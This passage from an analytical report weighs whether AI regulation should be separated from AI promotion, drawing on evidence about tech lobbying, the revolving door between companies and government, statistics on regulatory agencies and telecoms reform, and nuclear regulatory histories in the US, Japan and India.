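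Official logs also have gaps. Varun Chandra, a business adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, held 16 undisclosed meetings with six large American technology companies between October 2024 and October 2025. The topics included AI and changes to regulation, according to a Guardian investigation carried by Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* explained that British political advisers do not have to publish such meetings, and that the Guardian needed 12 months of information requests to confirm these. In The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?*, two researchers say they received little or no information when they asked seven European governments for records of their AI meetings with large technology companies.

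### What a ratio of ten to one would show

Suppose a minister met AI companies 60 times in a year and consumer groups six times. If 120 companies and 12 consumer groups had asked for meetings, she accepted half the requests from each side, and the imbalance reflects who asked. If 80 companies and 30 groups had asked, she accepted 75 per cent of the companies' requests and 20 per cent of the groups', which looks much more like favouritism. Equal acceptance rates could still hide a problem, because a group that has only two staff or expects to be refused may never ask.

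Accounting for the agendas could change the ratio again. If 45 of the company meetings were about data centres and investment, and the other 15 and all six consumer meetings were about safety rules, the relevant ratio would be 2.5 to one. Published logs seldom give enough detail to calculate this. DSIT (2026) describes a meeting between technology secretary Liz Kendall and Microsoft only as an "introductory meeting to discuss UK Tech landscape". A minister planning strict rules would also need to meet often with the companies she meant to regulate.

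The most important evidence is what the minister decided afterwards. A researcher would need the draft rule from before the meetings, each side's requests, the advice of her staff and the final text. If companies asked her to delete ten clauses and she deleted only one, which her safety staff also considered unworkable, the 60 meetings achieved little. If she deleted eight against written safety advice and repeated the companies' reasons, the ratio would help explain how they persuaded her. A critic would still have to show that the eight clauses served the public.

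*Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025), by the British campaign group The Citizens, reports that Kyle invited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to "sense check" the government's AI policy and offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition authority. Such an offer comes closer to evidence of influence than a count of meetings does, but it does not show that the regulator changed a decision.

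### Moves between companies and government

Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in which people moved between government and AI companies or held conflicting roles in both. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten cases, officials still owned part of a company while in office.

The interviews by Wei and colleagues include examples of people moving from government to AI companies. Cédric O, formerly France's digital minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, moved to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes two lobbying firms, one run by a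 former Google lawyer and the other by a retired congressman.

None of these sources gives the number of officials who worked on AI policy and stayed in government, so ten cases could be a large or tiny share. Neither study looked for cases in India, where the documented contact between industry and government takes other forms, such as the three industry bodies on the IT ministry's expert committee.

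The prospect of an industry job can give officials a reason to write AI rules as well as a reason to keep them weak. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Limits on such moves can also make it harder for governments to recruit the people they need who understand the technology.

### Testing the best-documented case

The lobbying record is fullest for the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the industry's demands with the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted the rules delayed until at least 12 months after the supporting standards or guidance appeared. Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act. DigitalEurope and another association also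 asked for an end to the public registration of systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed this change.

| Part of Carpenter and Moss's test | Evidence on the delay | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A defensible account of the public interest | The AI Act of 2024, which set the original dates | Yes |
| Policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's | Stand-alone high-risk systems got 16 more months without the duties | Towards industry, yes; away from the public interest, disputed |
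| The industry acted deliberately | Written demands from Meta and trade associations | Yes |
| Its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move | Similar demands and frequent meetings | Plausible but not established |

The second row is disputed because the late standards had worried businesses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, and because a duty may protect nobody if companies do not know how to meet it. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites unclear governance and unexpectedly high compliance costs. According to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure*, the Commission denies that lobbying shaped the package and says civil society had an equal opportunity to contribute. An equal chance to send in comments is worth less if commissioners spend most of their meetings with business.

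Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta did not get the pause it wanted for the whole Act, and legislators added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

A company's demand and a government's proposal can also look more alike than they are. In the data protection part of the package, Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that abused the right of access. Both changes would help Google, but the Commission did not copy Google's text. The evidence that lobbying influenced the AI delay would be stronger if an internal draft had kept the original date and the Commission had then changed it after meeting a company, without any new information about the standards.

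### When developers ask for rules

Baird (2026) reports in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that by October 2026 leaders of the main frontier developers were calling for a slowdown and for government regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role. Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, considers these calls abnormal because industries "do not typically lobby for their own regulation", although Stigler thought they often did. In Britain, the business secretary rejected compulsory testing in December even though some people in the leading laboratories had told the prime minister that intervention was needed.

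Self-interest could explain what kind of regulation developers want. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's lobbying disclosures list AI safety standards as a topic but do not show what its lobbyists asked for. None of this evidence explains why officials resist regulation.

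Capture within government could explain the resistance, but it is hard to show. The US Congress has made no commitment on frontier testing that officials could be accused of ignoring. Britain's business secretary did depart from Labour's promise of binding rules, but he cited access to American models as a reason.

A better explanation may be that neither developers nor governments want to slow down alone. A developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to a rival, but it loses much less if the law makes every developer wait. It can sincerely want a rule it would not adopt by itself. A government faces the same problem with other countries, so a minister can believe the developers' warnings and still refuse to legislate first. This explanation would be wrong if developers supported only tests they already run, or if ministers still refused to legislate after other countries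 had agreed to the same rule.

Developers also disagree with one another. Meta, the largest lobbying spender in the third quarter of 2026, had asked the EU a year earlier to stop enforcing its AI Act. A count of logged meetings with "industry" can therefore include companies that want opposite things.

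## Statistical studies of agencies with competing duties

AI regulation is too new to have produced data on whether separating it from promotion improves safety. There is more data on older regulators, including performance scores for nearly every US federal programme and decades of figures on telephone lines. On average, American agencies that combine regulation with other work score worse, and phone service in developing countries improved more where privatisation was accompanied by a separate regulator. Neither result shows that splitting an agency prevents serious accidents.

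### American agencies with one job or several

The broadest comparison, covering 144 US federal agencies, comes from Carrigan, whose 2012 thesis became the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* He took his scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used to grade about 1,000 programmes between 2002 and 2008. The office also sorted programmes by type, such as regulation, grants, loans or research. Carrigan classed an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

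PART graded each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which measured how far a programme met its goals. He averaged it across each agency's programmes, giving those with larger budgets more weight. He also used a federal staff survey from 2006 and 2008 to measure how clear each agency's goals were to its employees.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score (out of 100) | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
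|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points below the other two groups combined. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, and the same when he compared agencies within the same department. Given his margins of error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book says that these agencies scored 32 per cent lower than other regulators and 17 per cent lower than non-regulators. The review appears to have divided each gap by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 24 and 15 per cent.

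The graders may have been biased. They worked for a Republican president, and more conservative agencies received better scores. A political difference as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with an 11-point difference in scores, more than the penalty for having several purposes. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes that earlier studies also found that liberal agencies fared worse under PART. Carrigan's controls account for such bias only if it affected agencies within a department similarly, or if outside experts correctly rated how liberal or conservative each agency was.

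He found that regulation and other work suffered about equally in multiple-purpose agencies, where regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes scored 48.2. This counts against the usual account of dual mandates, in which such agencies neglect regulation for the sake of their other work. If they did, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the rest.

That result does not rule out neglect of safety, because PART graded programmes on written goals, while the multitask model predicts neglect of unmeasured work. The Cato review makes the related point that a regulator could score well by efficiently doing something harmful.

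The other work done by agencies in Carrigan's sample was also often quite unlike promotion. For example, an agency that inspected factories and paid for unrelated research would count as multiple-purpose. His 2018 article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, is closer to the AI case. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, as India's IT ministry may have to do with AI start-ups.

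### Why Carrigan doubts that splitting would help

The usual explanation for the lower scores is that having several purposes leaves staff unsure of their priorities. Carrigan found some support for this in his main comparison, where adding the staff survey reduced the gap associated with having several purposes from 9.5 points to 8.2. Adding the survey made almost no difference when he compared agencies within the same department. So either most of the gap has some other cause, or the survey question measured confusion poorly.

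Carrigan suggests that much of the remainder comes from poor coordination between groups that an agency has kept apart to avoid conflict. He bases this partly on the history of the US offshore drilling regulator. If he is right, splitting the agency in two would make coordination between the groups even harder.

In his formal model, a government cannot predict whether next year will bring a wave of accidents or a wave of promising new companies. A combined agency can move engineers to wherever they are needed, while two separate agencies would each tend to keep their own. This flexibility is most useful when events affect the two goals in unrelated ways, and less useful when the same events help or harm both, because the government can then plan the division of staff in advance.

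A review from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Carrigan's own research centre, uses his work to describe a cycle. Governments combine agencies to improve coordination, split them when one job suffers, and may combine them again when coordination fails.

Carrigan's finding that multiple-purpose regulators perform worse is based on data from 144 agencies. Those data compare different agencies and do not follow any agency through a split, so his doubt about splitting such regulators is based mainly on one case history and a model. That doubt is a good reason to examine which tasks depend on each other before dividing them, but it is not evidence that past splits failed.

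### Measuring a regulator's independence

Other researchers have asked how free regulators are from ministers. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known index of formal independence, which he applied to more than a hundred regulators in Western Europe. The index covers legal provisions on five subjects: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its finances and staff, and its regulatory powers. Gilardi scored each provision from 0 to 1, averaged the scores within each subject, and then averaged the five results.

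Suppose the head of a new AI regulator serves a five-year term, which scores 0.6. A single minister appoints her (0) and can dismiss her only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). The three scores average 0.42. If the law let the minister dismiss her at will, the average would fall to 0.2.

Averaging treats every subject as equally important, though protection from dismissal may matter far more than who approves the staffing plan. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, instead treats independence as a hidden trait that legal provisions reveal to different degrees, much as exam questions reveal ability. An examiner learns more from a question that separates strong students from weak ones than from one that everybody answers correctly. Hanretty and Koop's statistical model estimates from the data how much each provision reveals,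 so the researcher does not have to choose the weights.

Both methods measure only what is written in law. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compares the formal and actual independence of 16 Western European regulators. It gives each agency one score for formal independence and others for its actual freedom from politicians and from the companies it regulated. Maggetti found that legal protection was neither sufficient nor necessary for independence in practice, since some agencies scored higher on formal independence than on actual independence and others scored lower. An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of political actors able to block a change in policy also helped explain how freely it acted.

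Sixteen agencies are too few to settle whether legal independence matters for actual independence, and Hanretty and Koop later found in a different sample that it does. The two findings are compatible, because legal protection can make agencies more independent on average without guaranteeing that any particular agency is independent.

These indices also do not measure whether a regulator has a duty to promote its industry. A body whose head has secure tenure and which controls its own budget could still have that duty, while a body that only regulates could depend on a minister for every appointment.

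### Separate regulators and telephone service

Telecommunications has the most data because so many countries reformed it within a few years. Typically, a ministry or state monopoly had run the phones, and the government sold the monopoly, let in competitors and created a regulator, in an order that varied by country. The number of countries with a national telecoms regulator rose from 12 in 1990 to 101 by the end of 2000, according to surveys by the United Nations telecoms agency, ITU.

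Wallsten (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, followed 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. In simplified form, he estimated

lines per person = a·(competitors) + b·(privatised) + c·(separate regulator) + d·(privatised × separate regulator) + other factors

The other factors included income, a constant for each country and an adjustment for each year. The country constants remove lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the yearly adjustments remove worldwide trends, such as cheaper equipment. In this equation, privatisation is associated with a change of b where there is no separate regulator and b + d where there is one.

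Wallsten found that privatisation alone was associated with fewer main lines per person. A separate regulator offset much of that loss. Privatisation combined with a regulator was also associated with more connection capacity and higher labour efficiency. Competition from mobile operators had the most consistent benefits, including more lines and cheaper local calls.

Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002), in *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, used a larger sample of 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries that combined privatisation, competition and an independent regulator had 8 per cent more main lines and 21 per cent higher productivity than in years of partial or no reform. These gains come from all three reforms together, so they do not show what the regulator contributed. Technology and other outside factors raised the number of lines per person by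 about 5 per cent a year and productivity by 9 per cent, so the gains from full reform equalled roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The order of reform also seems to matter. Wallsten (2002), in *Does sequencing matter?*, found that countries that set up a separate regulator before privatising had more telecoms investment and more fixed and mobile phones than those that did not. Investors also paid more for phone companies in those countries, perhaps because they demanded a discount where they could not tell what rules they would face. Fink and colleagues found that countries had fewer lines if they let in competitors after privatisation than if they did both at once.

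Electricity shows a similar but weaker pattern. Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, studied 25 countries from 1985 to 2001. Those that created an independent regulator before privatising generated more electricity and had more capacity. Only introducing competition before privatising was associated with better use of that capacity. The three economists acknowledge that their sample probably favours countries with the most significant reforms.

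### India's telecom regulator

India let private companies into telecoms before it had a separate regulator. In the mid-1990s its Department of Telecommunications ran most of the phone network, made telecoms policy and licensed the private companies that would compete with it. The department was promoter, owner and regulator at once, as the IT ministry now is for some AI companies.

Parliament created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997 but left licensing with the Department of Telecommunications. When the department moved to let MTNL, the state-controlled phone company in Delhi and Mumbai, offer mobile service, TRAI argued that the department needed its recommendation first. The Delhi High Court ruled in July 1998 that no recommendation was needed. In January 2000 the same court struck down TRAI's plan for callers to pay for calls to mobile phones and for networks to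 share the revenue, because TRAI had no power to change the terms of existing licences.

The government rewrote the law later that month. The department now had to ask for TRAI's advice before issuing new licences, though it could still reject the advice. TRAI gained the power to set the terms on which networks connect, even where older licences set different terms, and a new tribunal took over disputes. The same reform removed all of TRAI's serving members, which showed future members that ministers could dismiss them by changing the law. Gilardi's index would record TRAI's new formal powers but not this risk of dismissal.

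In October 2000 the government moved the department's phone network into BSNL, a new company wholly owned by the state. This separated the operator from the licensor, but both still answered to the same minister.

Mobile subscriptions grew from about 2 million in early 2000 to more than 25 million four years later. Part of this growth came from changes other than the reform of TRAI. In 1999 the government replaced heavy fixed licence fees with a share of revenue, it then licensed more operators, and handsets became cheaper. But investors who had watched the department win in court probably valued a regulator with clearer powers.

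India's telecom department kept the power to grant licences after the country created a separate regulator, which could only advise on who got one. In 2008, more than a decade after the regulator was created, the department issued 122 licences at prices set in 2001. The Supreme Court cancelled all of them in 2012 because the process had been arbitrary, though a trial court later acquitted the minister of corruption. An AI regulator would be in much the same position as the telecom regulator if it could recommend tests but the IT ministry decided whether to require them.

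### The selection problem

Governments do not choose at random which agencies to split or when. This *selection problem* can make a reform look better or worse than it was.

Suppose an industry averages four serious accidents a year, with the number varying by chance. After a year with eight, parliament splits the agency responsible for the industry. The best guess for the next year is four, even if the split achieves nothing. A researcher who compared only those two years would conclude that the split had halved the accidents.

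A better comparison would use a similar industry whose agency was not split. If accidents there also rose to eight and then fell to five, the evidence suggests that the split prevented one accident, not four. This comparison could still mislead, because a disaster also brings new managers, bigger safety budgets and closer attention from journalists, all of which could coincide with the split.

The telecoms studies face a different form of the problem, because a government willing to create a regulator is probably willing to make other improvements too. Wallsten warns that the presence of a regulator in his results is better read as a sign of a country's readiness to reform than as a measure of what the regulator did. His country constants remove differences that stay the same over time, but they cannot remove the effect of a new willingness to reform that leads a government to create a regulator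 and cut red tape in the same year. *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, which covers 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010, starts from the fact that governments choose the order of their reforms.

Carrigan's estimate of a 9.5-point penalty for combining jobs in one agency could be too low or too high. He points out that if governments had already broken up the worst multiple-purpose agencies, those left in the sample would be the better ones, and the true penalty would be larger. But legislators may give several jobs to one agency when the work is unusually tangled. Such agencies might score badly however the government arranged them, and the true penalty would then be smaller.

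### From phone lines to rare accidents

The telecoms results would apply poorly to AI safety even without the selection problem, because the studies measure success by telephone lines, investment and productivity, which are the goals of a promotion mission. An independent telecoms regulator can serve these goals by assuring investors that the state will not seize their profits or favour its own company, whereas a safety regulator may have to slow investment. Evidence that independence attracts investment is therefore useful to a government that fears a regulator will scare investors away, but it does not show that independence reduces harm.

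Severe accidents are also too rare for this kind of statistical study. Wallsten's panel covers 30 countries over 14 years, and each of its 420 country-years can supply a count of phone lines. Suppose he had instead studied a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any country in any year, and that a separate regulator halved that chance. If half the country-years had such a regulator, he should expect about one disaster among them and two among the rest. There would be a 39 per cent chance that the country-years with separate regulators had at least as many disasters as the others, so he could easily conclude that the regulators had no effect when they had halved the risk.

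Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could give researchers more to count. But people report more of them to a regulator they trust, so a rising number could mean either that systems have become more dangerous or that trust in the regulator has grown. Surprise tests on a random sample of AI systems in use would avoid this problem, because the failure rate would not depend on people's willingness to report.

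## Case histories of separation: nuclear power

Where severe accidents are too rare to compare statistically, regulators' histories can at least show how separating promotion from regulation changed their decisions. Nuclear power in the United States is the most useful case because the government separated the two jobs in stages between 1957 and 1975.

### One commission with two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), an official history, reports that the AEC considered safety important but growth more urgent. Its leaders feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors, and American utilities hesitated over the cost. Officials found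 it easier to assume that the safety questions would be resolved than that the reactors would be built. The multitask model predicts similar behaviour.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was pending, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit that August by three votes to one.

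Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said the AEC would not ordinarily issue one until it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". Few allegations of capture within government rest on such direct evidence. Vance knowingly put the programme's timetable ahead of the commission's normal practice. But he also thought further work would very probably settle the safety doubts, and the company still had to settle them before it could get an operating licence. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reactor opened and that two of its 103 fuel assemblies later melted without releasing radiation.

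The permit angered the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, and the committee's staff studied whether to create two agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the safety experts a permanent legal role, made their reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. These changes made it harder for the AEC to hide its own experts' warnings, but the same commissioners could still overrule them.

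### Separate managers, same commissioners

In December 1960 the safety experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called for a separation "at the highest level practicable" in *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They raised the possibility of two agencies but preferred, for the time being, to keep both groups inside the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). One commissioner would specialise in safety, and licensing and inspection would have their own chain of command. The committee also wanted the technical staff to have some influence over the AEC's safety research.

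The AEC adopted part of this plan. In 1961 it transferred the regulatory staff from its general manager to a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved them from its headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. This was functional separation, since the regulators had their own head and building but worked for the same five commissioners.

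A dispute over emergency cooling showed the limits of the arrangement. A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s, experts relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that system failed, but as reactors grew, the safety committee warned that a molten core might break through it. An AEC task force accepted in 1967 that it could, and emergency cooling became the public's main protection.

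Nobody had tested emergency cooling at close to full size. The AEC was planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to do this, but it diverted money from that project and from other safety research to the breeder programme, over the complaints of the regulatory staff and the safety committee. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

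The result showed that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident might be wrong, although the model differed too much from a real reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, to prove that existing systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers. It then published interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Walker links this haste to pressure from utilities for faster licences and to the AEC chairman's campaign for White House support for the breeder reactor.

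Scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The commission had to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings led to small but important changes to the standards.

The regulatory staff had seen the problem and asked for research, so separate management had given them independent judgment. But it had not given them a research budget or control over what the AEC disclosed. India's AI Safety Institute could be in a similar position inside the IndiaAI Mission.

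The AEC could also be strict while it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from power stations about a hundredfold, despite industry protests. That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told nuclear executives that the AEC would act as "a referee serving the public interest" and no longer fight their battles. Court defeats and public distrust had changed the AEC's priorities before Congress restructured it.

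### The 1974 split and Three Mile Island

Critics of nuclear power had long wanted separate agencies for regulation and promotion, but President Richard Nixon proposed the split because, after the Arab oil embargo, he wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974, and on 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and a new energy research agency took over promotion (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

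| Step | What changed | What promotion and regulation still had in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Safety experts' reports became public; hearings became compulsory | Managers, commissioners and budget |
| 1961 | Regulatory staff got their own director | Commissioners and research budget |
| 1963 | Regulatory staff moved to another town | Commissioners and research budget |
| 1975 | Regulation moved to a separate agency | Former AEC staff and their outlook |

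In a blog post, the NRC (2014) wrote that the United States had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating the regulator from the promoter. An investigation four years after the split had been much less favorable.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. Kemeny's commission reported that "some of the old promotional philosophy still influences" the practices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the NRC had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. It found that important officials just below the top of the agency still held the old outlook.

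The Kemeny Commission reported that a new plant could get its licence without solving a safety problem if the NRC labelled the problem "generic", meaning that several plants had it. The NRC had no strict procedure to make sure that anyone else solved it. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new standards to old plants. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island still had unresolved safety issues 13 months after receiving its operating licence.

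This is the best evidence in the American record that a promotional outlook can survive structural separation. A new agency that takes over the old one's staff also takes over their habits, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict. But the Kemeny Commission also criticised much that had little to do with promotion. NRC staff concentrated on equipment and neglected operator training, and the five commissioners were unsure what their job was. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace them with a single administrator from outside the agency, but the NRC kept its five commissioners.

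The accident seems to have changed the NRC more than the split had. The agency then put two resident inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and began to collect operating data systematically. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. An AEC that still both promoted and regulated nuclear power might have reacted the same way, so the later strictness is weak evidence for separation.

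### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its main nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), set up in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and officials moved between regulatory and promotional posts. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, checked NISA's work.

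On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and could demand documents. In July 2012 it called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but NISA did not make TEPCO act on this.

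The inquiry found regulatory capture, and its evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than any yet available on AI. Power companies had lobbied through their trade federation to delay or weaken safety requirements, and the regulators had gone along. The promotional ministry had its own interest in delaying or weakening the requirements, so capture by industry and capture within government probably reinforced each other.

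Moving NISA out of the ministry might not have been enough. The Nuclear Safety Commission was already outside the ministry in the early 1990s, but it had few staff of its own. It asked power companies to write the justification for not planning for a long power failure, even though the commission was supposed to judge that argument.

In September 2012, Japan's parliament replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with the consent of both houses, and the law guarantees their independence. The NRA is administratively part of the environment ministry. In 2014 it absorbed an organisation of several hundred technical specialists, which reduced its dependence on nuclear companies for expertise.

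Japanese lawmakers also tried to address the problem the Kemeny Commission had found. Most of the NRA's first officials came from NISA, so the law barred staff from later moving to government bodies that promote nuclear power. For the first five years it allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases. The ban gives officials less reason to please former colleagues, but it does not stop former ministry officials from rising inside the NRA. By mid-2022 they held the top three posts in its secretariat.

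The NRA has repeatedly ruled against plant operators. It refused to extend the deadline for building backup control centres against terrorist attacks, and Kyushu Electric, which missed the deadline, had to shut a reactor at Sendai in 2020. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, after finding serious security failures, and it kept the ban until December 2023. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor, its first outright refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly.

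Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. The NRA was only partly responsible for the drop. Owners closed many old reactors that were too expensive to upgrade, and courts and local governments delayed others. The public was also much more afraid of nuclear power than before 2011, so even NISA might have become stricter. However, separation directly affected the Tsuruga decision, which rested on a technical judgement that the promoting ministry had no power to change.

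The government has since returned one decision to the ministry, which is how long reactors may operate. After Fukushima, nuclear safety law had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. A May 2023 law moved the limit into electricity law and let the industry minister exclude from the count any time a reactor had spent shut down for regulatory reviews or court orders. The NRA approved the associated safety rules by four votes to one, with the geologist Akira Ishiwatari objecting that the change did not rest on new scientific or safety findings. The ministry can't keep an unsafe reactor open on its own, because the NRA still has to approve each ageing reactor at least every ten years.

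### The duty to separate, and India's incomplete version

Countries with nuclear power have a treaty duty to separate regulating it from promoting it, and no equivalent duty exists for AI. Under Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member must "take the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of "any other body or organization concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

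The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to separate the functions of regulating and promoting nuclear power, rather than the organizations, so a government can argue that a regulator inside a promoting ministry complies. Japan was already a member when it put its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), inside such a ministry. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged NISA effectively independent, though it suggested that Japanese law should make this clearer. Members review one another's reports at regular meetings, but the convention has no penalties, and Japan's case suggests that such reviews can miss the difference between formal and actual independence.

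India has been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety since 2005, but it has long kept its nuclear regulator only partly separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) by executive order in 1983. The board could inspect reactors and order changes, but it reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the Department of Atomic Energy. That department builds and runs the country's nuclear plants through companies it controls, so the chairman was also responsible for making the nuclear programme succeed.

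India's national auditor examined the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) in 2012. It found that the AERB was legally a subordinate body with delegated powers, that it could not make its own rules, and that the fines for violations were too low to deter anyone. The board had also never written the national radiation safety policy that its founding order required. About 91 per cent of the medical X-ray units the auditor counted were operating without registration. Under the multitask model, a promotional department would neglect routine work such as registering clinics. But a small staff would explain the missing registrations equally well, and the X-ray units had little to do with nuclear promotion.

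India's government introduced a bill in September 2011, after Fukushima, to replace the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) with a regulator set up by statute. Critics pointed out that ministers would still be able to give the new body directions and even dissolve it. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2014. An IAEA team recommended in 2015 that India write the board's independence into law, but the old arrangement continued for another decade.

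In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced the 1962 atomic energy law and opened nuclear power to private companies. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times what it had when the law passed. The act established the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) in statute, so ministers can no longer abolish it by executive order. It also gave the board the power to issue, suspend and cancel safety authorisations. But the Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that recommends the board's members, so the promoters still influence who regulates them.

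India made its nuclear regulator more independent when it needed private investors, who may prefer a regulator that does not belong to their state-owned competitor. As with telecoms, a growth programme gave the government a reason for the change. The same could happen in Indian AI if foreign developers came to distrust a ministry that holds shares in their rivals.

### Did a safety-only regulator stop construction?

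American critics of the NRC have complained for decades that its caution stopped the country building reactors. President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the small number authorised since, of which only two have entered commercial operation.

Critics add that caution about nuclear power also causes deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. If regulation led a utility to build a coal plant instead of a reactor, it probably increased deaths even though the regulator met all its safety goals.

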